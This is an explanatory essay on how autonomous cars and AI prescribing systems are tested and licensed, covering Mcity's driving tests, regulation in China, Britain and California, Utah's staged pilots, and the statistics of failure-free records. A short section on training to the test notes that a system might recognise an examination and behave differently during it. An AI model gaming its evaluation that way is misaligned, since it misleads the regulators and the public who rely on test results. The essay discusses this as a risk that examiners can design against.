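|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Make an unprotected left turn | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning left across its path | 56% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car entering its lane | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |

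Three runs are not many for a system whose behavior varies. If a car crashes in one in five runs of a particular case, it will complete three runs without crashing about half the time.

The pass mark is also based only on collisions. At the crosswalk, Autoware usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path, but in six of 150 runs it drove through the spot less than a second after the pedestrian had cleared it. Liu and colleagues record this behaviour separately, as a measure of caution. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle* (2024) instead combines the Mcity procedure with a scoring system that can distinguish a comfortable pass from a narrow one.

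The team also tested a real Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. Tesla's software passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills that Autoware had failed. Ten cases are far too few to certify those skills, and the team meant only to show that the method works on a physical track. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Autoware's results therefore show that the test can expose a poor driver, but not how well the best cars drive.

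### Making danger common enough to measure

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often the car would crash by putting it in simulated traffic for whole laps of a route. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a plain simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The simulator therefore makes dangerous encounters more frequent, then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for the increase.

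At each moment, the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It does this by multiplying the natural probability of each thing a vehicle might do by the estimated chance that this would lead to a crash. It then makes that vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others behave normally. If a driver would naturally run a red light in one of 10,000 encounters and the simulator raises this to one in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

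If *p* is the natural probability of everything the other vehicles did on a lap and *q* is its probability in the simulator, a crash on that lap counts as *p*/*q* of a crash. In the red-light example, 10,000 simulated encounters would include about 1,000 red-light runners. If the tested car hit 200 of them, the weighted total would be 0.2 crashes per 10,000 encounters, or one in 50,000 natural encounters. An unaltered simulation would need about 50,000 encounters to produce one such crash.

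Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated crash rate of one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones, at 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00. The team had adjusted how often the simulated drivers failed to notice other vehicles until their crashes matched the records, which makes the agreement less impressive.

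The reweighting avoids bias over enough laps, but it can't correct mistakes in the simulated traffic. The simulator also estimates which encounters are dangerous using a model of human driving in place of the tested car, so it may seldom produce situations that are easy for people but difficult for the machine. Keeping some natural behaviour reduces this problem. The testers also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of making it find them with its sensors. The result therefore estimates how well it makes decisions with perfect vision, and the complete system could crash more often.

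The laps also revealed faults that nobody had designed a scenario to find. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes changed its path to avoid an entering car and then became stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so testers relying on the assumption about similar cases would miss this kind of failure. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

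### Fifty left turns out of fifty

Liu's proposals for a driving test include an unprotected left turn, in which the car must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Suppose a car makes this turn 50 times at one junction without a collision. If the testers used the same approaching car at the same speed and distance every time, the result mainly shows that the test car handles that one case reliably. Success with 50 different combinations of speed and distance would be much better evidence that it can make the turn safely.

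Even then, a car with a perfect score can have a serious weakness. Autoware had a collision rate of 2.56% over 273 runs of Mcity's unprotected left turn, or seven crashes. A car with the same rate would have about a 27% chance of passing all 50 runs in a test drawn at random from those conditions. With 95% confidence, 50 passes rule out only collision rates above about 6%. These are not collision rates for everyday driving, because the test deliberately includes many difficult turns.

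The score is weaker evidence about other junctions, where parked cars might hide approaching traffic or pedestrians might be crossing the side road. On its simulated laps, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would keep going, even though that car faced a red light. A test with only one oncoming car could not have revealed this fault. Autoware's results at and away from crosswalks also show that success at one task can be weak evidence of success at a similar one.

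The 50 passes are useful mainly as a baseline for the next software version. The old result might still apply if engineers changed only the parking software and could show that nothing in the turn depends on it, but it might not if they retrained a network that controls all the car's driving. Repeating the 50 runs would show whether the new version still handled those cases, and would take little effort in simulation. But the more often developers use the same runs, the more likely they are to fit the software to them. Saripalli would test updates by the same comparison with human drivers.

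A newly licensed driver will probably improve with practice, including in conditions the driving test did not cover. Fortune (2015) reported an argument that driverless cars were different, because driving in good conditions would not make them better in rough ones. They would need a software upgrade, although the article noted that machine learning could change that. A frozen system still needs an upgrade to improve.

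### Training to the test

A fixed test makes results easy to compare across manufacturers, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to prepare for its particular cases. In Mcity's cut-in scenario, the other car always keeps a constant speed and follows the same mathematical curve into the lane. A developer could tune a system to recognise this movement and brake early without making it better at handling a driver who hesitates halfway across.

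Preparing for a test can be useful. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, write that they have put a range of commercial systems through the licensing test and found several deficiencies that required changes to the driving algorithms. The test was useful if those changes enabled the cars to handle a whole class of situations, but not if they only corrected the cases that the cars had failed.

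To tell whether a system has learned the skills or only the test, examiners can publish the skills and the method for generating cases, then draw new cases for each examination. A car that passes every published case but crashes in 5% of new ones has probably learned only the test. The Driving Intelligence Test already varies the traffic on each lap, which Liu and colleagues say reduces the risk of gaming.

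Keeping a fixed set of cases secret would work less well than using new ones, because a self-driving car can record what its sensors detect during the examination, and its manufacturer could then recreate those cases in its own simulator. However, new cases offer limited protection against a system that can recognise an examination and behave differently during it.

When examiners draw new cases, one manufacturer may get a harder set than another. Mcity's risk levels could help examiners keep the difficulty similar, much as a driving examiner might choose a different route with the same number of difficult junctions.

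### Who sets the test

No US federal agency required self-driving vehicles to pass a driving test when Liu called for a national one in October 2024. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reported that no federal rules specifically covered self-driving vehicles and that the government's voluntary guidelines included no driving test. Liu noted that Europe and China already had basic third-party tests, while the US relied on companies to certify themselves. Liu and McGuire later proposed tests that either industry or third parties could run, with manufacturers still allowed to self-certify after passing.

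China has moved further towards a compulsory examination. Its first mandatory standard for highly automated cars and trucks takes effect on July 1, 2027. The standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The authorities will review the manufacturer's safety documents and assess its ability to manage safety, and third-party organisations will test the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads.

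The tests are only one part of that approval and are, in the standard's wording, confirmatory. This is sensible, because a few days of testing could not show that a system is as safe as a careful driver. Most of the evidence for that has to come from the manufacturer's process and documents. One 2022 standard for these tests sets out the track-test methods and the conditions for passing, as Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles*. Manufacturers can therefore prepare for the tests.

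China may also require automated vehicles to pass a test of traffic rules before manufacturers can produce or import them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes a draft law that would impose this requirement and have a qualified testing institution run the test. The government has separately published a draft of a mandatory standard for the test's content and methods.

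According to the same guide, international rules are still changing. Two UN instruments, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, now contain provisions on automated driving systems. In November 2026, the EU, China, the United States and four other countries proposed further work on both, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

Test writers need to understand the technology, but some of the people who understand it best work for the companies whose cars will be tested. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统道路通行规定符合性模拟仿真测试要求及方法* (2025), a standard for testing compliance with traffic rules in simulation, lists Baidu, which runs a robotaxi service, among its drafters alongside a research centre of the Ministry of Public Security. In Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer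 group, proposed that a panel of third-party experts, funded by applicants' fees, should judge the scenarios and safety criteria.

Who wrote the test mattered in the Navy's autonomous helicopter trial. The trial worked much like a check flight, and it went much worse once Marines chose the landing sites. People who will use a machine or share the road with it may think of situations that neither its developers nor its examiners would include in a test.

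### A minimum standard

Koopman's main criticism of driving tests for machines is that the road test is only part of how people qualify. Applicants must also prove their age, and being 16 is a rough sign that someone can cope with ambiguity, foresee consequences and become more careful when a situation is unpredictable. The examiner can therefore assume that an applicant has this judgement, as with a pilot. Koopman sees no clear way to establish that a car has equivalent judgement, and considers machine learning especially bad at recognising situations it can't handle.

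Human tests also leave out most emergencies. Koopman asks whether anyone's driving test included a spin, a burst tyre or a loss of brakes. Examiners can partly solve this problem for machines by staging emergencies in simulation or on a track. When Mcity tested Autoware in a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. The lack of general judgement is harder to address, because examiners can only stage the emergencies they or their simulator can produce.

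Short tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. Autoware's estimated crash rate is about 1,000 times that of human drivers, yet a car with that rate would have a 94% chance of completing a 20-mile road test without a crash. The Driving Intelligence Test exists because no practical amount of ordinary driving would be enough to detect rare failures.

Liu replies that a driving test sets a minimum standard. It can keep a poorly performing car off the road, as a human test does with an incompetent driver, but Liu acknowledges that no test could prevent every crash. A company confident enough to deploy its cars on a large scale should find a basic test easy. The argument is sound for the Behavioral Competency Test, where one bad failure can be enough to reject a car even though a pass provides little information about its crash rate. It does not apply to the Driving Intelligence Test, which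 estimates safety and has to be judged on the accuracy of that estimate.

Koopman agrees that a self-driving car should be able to pass a driving test, but calls the skills tested "a minimum and insufficient set". Koopman wants authorities to also require evidence of rigorous engineering, with tests used to check that the process worked. China's new standard takes a similar approach. Liu and McGuire's proposal instead relies on the two Mcity tests and the manufacturer's own certification, and does not require the manufacturer to reveal proprietary AI data.

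Liu and McGuire cite Waymo's record as evidence of what self-driving cars can achieve. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. This is strong evidence against the suggestion that a machine cannot handle the unexpected well enough to drive safely, but it comes from years of driving rather than an examination.

A minimum standard can also mislead if people treat a pass as proof of safety. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. If so, the public may trust a machine that passes more than the test justifies, especially if the authority calls the result a driver's licence.

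## Permission that widens or shrinks with the operating record

A test that shows only minimum competence can still justify limited permission. Under staged permission, an authority first licenses a system for a few tasks in easy conditions and monitors how it performs. If the record meets criteria set in advance, the authority permits more tasks or harder conditions. If the record is bad, the authority can restrict the system further or withdraw its licence. The 2016 scheme for military systems was designed this way but remained a proposal. Utah now applies the method to software that prescribes medicines, and California and Britain apply versions of it to driverless cars, so there is some practical evidence of which problems it can detect.

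### Drug trials as a model

The driver of an ordinary car judges whether conditions suit its equipment, such as whether traffic is steady enough for cruise control. A self-driving car has to make that judgement itself. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that anyone can write an ordinary performance standard for this, because such standards assume known conditions. They compare the car to a new drug. Doctors start using a drug before anyone knows every factor that affects whether it works, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs in stages and keeps monitoring them afterwards.

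Under the proposal, the regulator would approve an "ensemble", which includes the hardware, the software, and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will drive and what it will meet there. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads is one ensemble. If the same truck, with the same software, starts delivering to any address in a city, it becomes part of a different ensemble and needs new tests.

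Engineers first test the car in simulation and on closed sites, varying the conditions to find out where it fails. Before the car uses public roads, the regulator should have full information about its hardware, its software, and the assumptions behind any performance predictions. Closely monitored road tests follow, in ideal conditions at first and then in harder ones. They end when the developer believes, and the regulator agrees, that the car can operate independently in its intended area.

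The car then drives in uncontrolled conditions, at first with trained engineers who log every intervention. The developer has to confirm that the car recognises and handles the range of situations it meets there, and measure how reliably it does so over an adequate period. London and Danks give little weight to a claim such as two million miles without an accident, because it leaves out the conditions in which the car was driving.

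The proposal leaves open how reliable the car must be. The regulator would set benchmarks, perhaps a tolerable accident rate or a number of hours without human intervention, and approve the car only for conditions in which it met them. The regulator would also need the power to keep a car off the market, monitor its performance after approval, require changes, and compel the developer to hand over all its test data in confidence.

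The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug keeps the same formula through its later trials, while developers constantly revise a car's software. London and Danks would have the regulator re-evaluate safety whenever any part of the ensemble changes, which could require many evaluations. Drug trials also usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. A car on a public road has no such control group, although its developer can compare it with human drivers on the same roads.

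### Dynamic certification

Danks later developed the idea with engineers under the name "dynamic certification". *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) defines it as repeatedly revising the permitted pairs of use and context. One pair might be delivering parcels in a suburb, and another delivering them in a city centre. A system goes through the same three stages of testing as in the 2018 proposal, but it can move back as well as forward.

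The main addition is a mathematical model, which engineers start before they build anything and correct as test results come in. To leave the laboratory, a system must do what its designers intended and perform well enough in this model. Engineers must then run controlled tests in the real world to find out where it fails and how much its surroundings vary. During supervised deployment, they measure its reliability and check whether its criteria for success match its users'. For instance, a robot could deliver every parcel on time but annoy pedestrians by blocking the pavement.

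The paper's example is a drone that delivers parcels in an area where a delivery robot also travels on the ground. The drone may fly only while it has a network connection, and it must land where it is if it loses the connection. An incident occurs if it lands where the robot is. The model represents the streets as a grid and has two unknown probabilities: *p*₁, the chance that the drone loses its connection, and *p*₂, the chance that it reconnects after landing. The requirement is ¬Crash U Goal, which means that the drone must reach its goal without a crash happening first.

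For each pair of values, a program finds the flying strategy with the best chance of meeting the requirement. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If tests later showed that the two differ, the engineers would use the model to recalculate.

The calculation can produce a limit for the licence, such as a *p*₁ of no more than 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit while a city full of concrete buildings did not. In the city, the developer could fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers. The drone could also fly from roof to roof, waiting on a roof until its way was clear. Bakirtzis and colleagues calculate that this strategy would succeed whatever the values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, but the drone might wait so long that battery life became a problem.

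A measurable limit like this is better than a general promise to monitor the drone, because a tester can measure *p*₁ in a new district before anyone flies parcels there. But the example is highly simplified. It assumes the ground robot moves at random, and nobody would license a drone that failed 7% of its deliveries. The limit also protects people only if losing the connection is the main way the drone can cause harm.

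Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, add that the regulator should restrict or revoke permission if performance declines or new risks appear. They acknowledge that the method needs much better models, simulators and standards than engineers have. They warn that without these it could become a checklist that reproduces the "deploy and monitor" regulation it is supposed to replace. Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a trial by a regulator.

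### What graduated licences did for teenagers

People have been licensed in stages for longer than autonomous systems have. Under graduated driver licensing, a teenager first drives with a supervisor, then alone with limits, and finally with a full licence. The limits usually cover night driving and young passengers, both of which make crashes more likely for new drivers.

*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared US states over about two decades. Where the rules restricted both night driving and passengers, 16-year-old drivers had about 26% fewer fatal crashes per capita, but 18-year-olds had about 12% more. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and others may have reached full licences with too little practice in difficult conditions. The study could not determine which explanation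 was right.

The result for 16-year-olds supports starting with a narrow operating envelope, because it keeps beginners out of the conditions in which they crash most. The result for 18-year-olds suggests that the limits may only postpone some of the risk until they end. A machine could have the same problem if its record came entirely from easy conditions.

Graduated licences mostly widen with age and time, but neither improves a frozen network. To widen a machine's licence, the authority therefore has to rely on evidence that the system can already handle the wider conditions.

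### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of a year each. Doctors usually check every decision in advance at first, and the company must reach a set rate of agreement with them before the checks become lighter. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current level of checking.

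On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes topical treatments. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a person.

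The first stage must last at least four weeks and the next at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Three other companies in the programme, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, have the narrower task of renewing existing prescriptions. Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Legion Health's numerical targets are stricter than Nolla's, at over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

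The table below shows how much each number of reviews could reveal about harmful prescriptions, assuming that the reviewers recognise every harmful prescription and that later patients resemble those in the review.

| Cases reviewed | Highest harmful rate still plausible if reviewers find none (95% confidence) | Chance of finding none if 1 in 100 is harmful | Chance of finding none if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
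|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic and Legion, before issue) | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, after issue) | 0.6% | Under 1% | 61% |
| 1,000 (Doctronic and Legion, after issue) | 0.3% | Almost zero | 37% |

Nolla's first stage can therefore catch an AI that often prescribes badly, but it would probably miss a fault that harms one patient in a thousand. Even 500 reviews would miss that fault more often than not. A check this limited may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause lasting harm, but it would be a much weaker basis for letting AI choose heart drugs.

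The agreement target is also fairly loose for a sample of 100 prescriptions. If the physicians disagreed with exactly five of the first 100, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 10%. An AI with a true rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of meeting the target. For Legion, barely passing on the first 250 requests would rule out true rates above about 3.6%, and barely passing on the next 1,000 would rule out rates above about 1.6%.

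These pilots use physicians' judgement as the standard for correct decisions, but a disagreement with a physician doesn't necessarily mean harm. One disagreement could concern the strength of a cream, while another could concern a growth that isn't acne. A single percentage would count both equally, so Doctronic has graded its disagreements by medical risk.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. This testing could make a gross error much less likely, depending on how closely the cases resembled Nolla's patients and who judged the answers. The live pilot adds evidence about how patients actually photograph their faces and answer the questions.

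The monthly sample is meant to detect a decline after the earlier checks have ended. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a software update makes one in 200 harmful. A monthly review of 100 prescriptions would have about a 39% chance of including a harmful one in the first month and a 78% chance over three months. By then, about 15 patients would have received a harmful prescription. Reviewing every reported side effect should speed up detection, but only for harm that patients notice and report.

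Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in using it to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. Its record with adult acne would be weak evidence of how well it would treat either infection. That record would be more relevant to teenagers with acne, but the state would still need evidence from teenage patients.

### An attempt to suspend a pilot

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended immediately suspending Doctronic's pilot. The board complained that the state had approved the agreement without consulting it and had put citizens at risk.

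The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so patients were getting the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

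This answer was reasonable for the pilot's stage at the time, because the AI could not yet send a renewal to a pharmacy by itself and suspension would have prevented little harm. But it didn't address the board's concern about what would happen later. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the US consumer group Public Citizen similarly objects to pilots in which physicians review only the first set of cases, because human review then becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

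The state later tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. With 192 drugs on the list, that was an average of 1.3 per drug, and a few common drugs could have accounted for nearly all the prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance. It also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list. Utah's medical board set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

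The early record was good but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet that the service benefited patients, because it had left most measurements of benefit until later stages.

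### Should the AI hold the licence?

Utah says it is not licensing AI to practise medicine. Every prescription is issued under a human physician's name and licence, even after physicians have stopped seeing most of the prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm and from advertising the pilot as a state endorsement.

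Others have proposed making the AI itself a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), the physician Eric Bressman and three colleagues ask whether it is time to license AI. A licence modelled on a doctor's could require examinations and supervised practice, limit the AI to a defined scope of work, and place it under a board with the power to discipline.

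Bressman supports licences for clinical AI but thinks Utah's route to one is too weak. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urges caution about pilots that look like a modest step.

A separate licence for the AI would have the advantage of making it obvious who, or what, had made each decision. Once physicians review only a tenth of the prescriptions, the physician named on the rest answers for decisions that they may never have seen. But, as with software that replaces a pilot, a company would still have to answer for the product and pay for any harm. Utah's arrangement at least gives a patient a physician, a company and an insurer to pursue.

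### How California takes permission back

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. The DMV can suspend one permit and leave another in force, so a company's permission can shrink as well as grow. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

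The California DMV cut back the operations of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, in 2023. On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet, and Cruise agreed. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

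The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24 but let it continue testing with safety drivers. It considered the cars unsafe for public operation and found that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had not at first disclosed that the car had dragged the woman.

The case supports London and Danks's argument that a regulator must be able to obtain all the relevant data. A company that controls the record can influence when its own permission shrinks. The case also shows that a good record in normal traffic can be a poor predictor of behaviour after a crash. The car pulled over, which is a sensible response to many faults, without recognising that someone was underneath it.

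California took a narrower step against Waymo on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

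Restricting the operating envelope made sense here because the faults concerned freeway closures and the cars had a strong overall safety record. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but an average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a weakness in a rare situation. California also acted before anyone was hurt, whereas it suspended Cruise's driverless permits only after a serious injury.

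A narrow restriction works only if the fault is confined to the conditions the authority has excluded. Barring the cars from freeways would deal with the fault if they mishandled the closure because of something particular to freeway signs or speeds. But if they generally failed to detect that people had closed a road, the same fault could appear on city streets, which also have closures and police officers. Regulators would need evidence about the cause, as well as a count of the incidents, before deciding how much of the envelope to restore.

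### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has a more explicit legal standard for how a self-driving car must perform. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An authorised vehicle must also be able to drive legally without a person controlling or monitoring it.

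The Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives. This entity is usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. The person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

Regulators will be able to issue compliance notices, impose fines, order a company to put right the effects of a breach, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have provided, and the penalties increase if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This rule directly addresses the problem California had with Cruise.

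Most of these provisions are not yet in force. The law firm Jones Day, in its guide *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, expects the full system to begin in late 2027. In the meantime, a pilot scheme lets companies run commercial services without a safety driver. The vehicle needs regulatory approval and, if it doesn't meet all the ordinary construction rules, a special order. A taxi-like or bus-like service also needs a passenger permit and the consent of the local licensing authority.

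British officials review the safety case, inspect how the company manages its operations, and carry out confirmatory tests of the car on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Britain combines this process and performance evidence before the service opens, then adds evidence from its operation. The operator must report collisions, traffic infractions and other safety events within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 30 days, and submit regular reports after that. It must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

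Jones Day expects initial passenger permits to last 12 to 18 months, and later ones up to five years. Officials can suspend, amend or withdraw a permit or special order over safety concerns. A poor record can also count against a company when it applies again, since it must show good repute to get a permit.

The pilot scheme is more flexible than Utah's fixed sequence of 100 and 500 patients, but its requirements are harder to predict. An applicant must make a convincing safety case and report bad events, but no set number of safe miles guarantees a wider area. A fixed number could easily mislead, though, because 50,000 miles on quiet roads would be poor evidence of safety in central London.

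### People who did not volunteer for the trial

Staged permission means learning from mistakes that may hurt people. A patient who uses Nolla's service gives informed consent and can see a doctor instead, but testing driverless cars on public roads exposes pedestrians who never agreed to take part and can't opt out. London and Danks accept that this is a serious ethical objection.

Supporters of staged permission argue that laboratories cannot reproduce everything on a road, so any car that will eventually drive there has to do some of its learning in public. A regulator with access to the data can at least stop the trial or change it on the public's behalf. This is a good argument for staged permission over an unsupervised launch, but a weaker one for having a trial at all, because whether to hold one also depends on what the public stands to gain.

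Society already accepts a similar risk from learner drivers, who practise on public roads among people who have not consented. But a mistake in shared software can affect a fleet rather than one car, so limiting the number of cars or patients is an important part of the protection. A fault that harms one patient in 500 would harm about 100 people in a service with 50,000 patients, but only about one person in a trial with 500.

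Compensation also helps. Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to insure against medical claims or cover the cost themselves. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car must generally compensate people the car injures while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Neither measure makes an injury acceptable, but victims should not have to identify the software fault that caused their injury before they are compensated.

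Delay can also lead to deaths if a machine is safer than the people it would replace. This argument is weak at the start of a trial, because nobody yet knows whether the machine is safer, and becomes stronger as evidence accumulates.

### The difficulty of withdrawing permission

The other main objection is that regulators may be slow to restrict a system once people depend on it. London and Danks worry that the industry could capture the regulator. They also note that the costs of strict rules fall on a few developers, who have a strong incentive to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly across the public. Utah's office must both protect the public and foster innovation, and these aims may conflict when a popular pilot has problems.

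California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits after the crash, partly because it did not immediately have a full account of what had happened. The state had let the company expand its paid service less than three months before the suspension. Its restriction on Waymo suggests that a regulator can act sooner when it has a less drastic option than shutting the service down. Passengers could still use Waymo on city streets, so the restriction disrupted far fewer journeys.

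Utah and Britain also grant permission that expires unless officials renew it, so the company has to make the case for continuing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it. A US pilot who could lose a licence has much stronger protection, including a right of appeal. That protection makes sense for someone's career, but giving it to an experimental product would make bad software harder to remove.

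Officials may hesitate to withdraw permission even when the law makes it easy. The Utah office describes numerical targets for moving forward but keeps withdrawal at its own discretion. A numerical trigger for moving backward would make hesitation easier to see. For instance, Nolla could go back to needing approval in advance whenever physicians disagreed with ten or more prescriptions in a monthly sample of 100. If the true rate of disagreement stayed at 5%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 15%, the first sample would have about a 94% chance of triggering it.

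## How much demonstrated performance is enough

Any numerical rule for widening or withdrawing permission depends on how much a run of good results can prove. For a record without failures, this can be worked out with a short calculation. A small test can support a modest claim about reliability, but no practical test can demonstrate the low failure rates that aviation expects of its most critical systems.

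### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a limit with 95% confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 0.3%.

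Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

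A 40-hour flight test without a failure, as long as the minimum flying time for a US private pilot, gives an upper limit of 3/40 failures per hour, or about one every 13 hours. An autopilot that failed that often would still complete the test without a failure one time in twenty. The same rule gives the 0.6% limit for the 500 supervised decisions in the second stage of Utah's acne pilot program. If the service then made 50,000 decisions a year, a clean record in that stage would still be consistent with up to 300 harmful decisions a year.

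One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. Testers who see one failure therefore need nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim, even if they are sure the failure was bad luck.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this target is less extreme than it sounds. If one system met it on every aircraft in a fleet of 1,000, there would still be about a 10% chance of that system failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years. The risk from all systems together would be higher, because each aircraft has many critical ones.

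Showing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. The fleet in that example would fly only about 100 million hours in its working life, so even a perfect record would fall short by a factor of 30.

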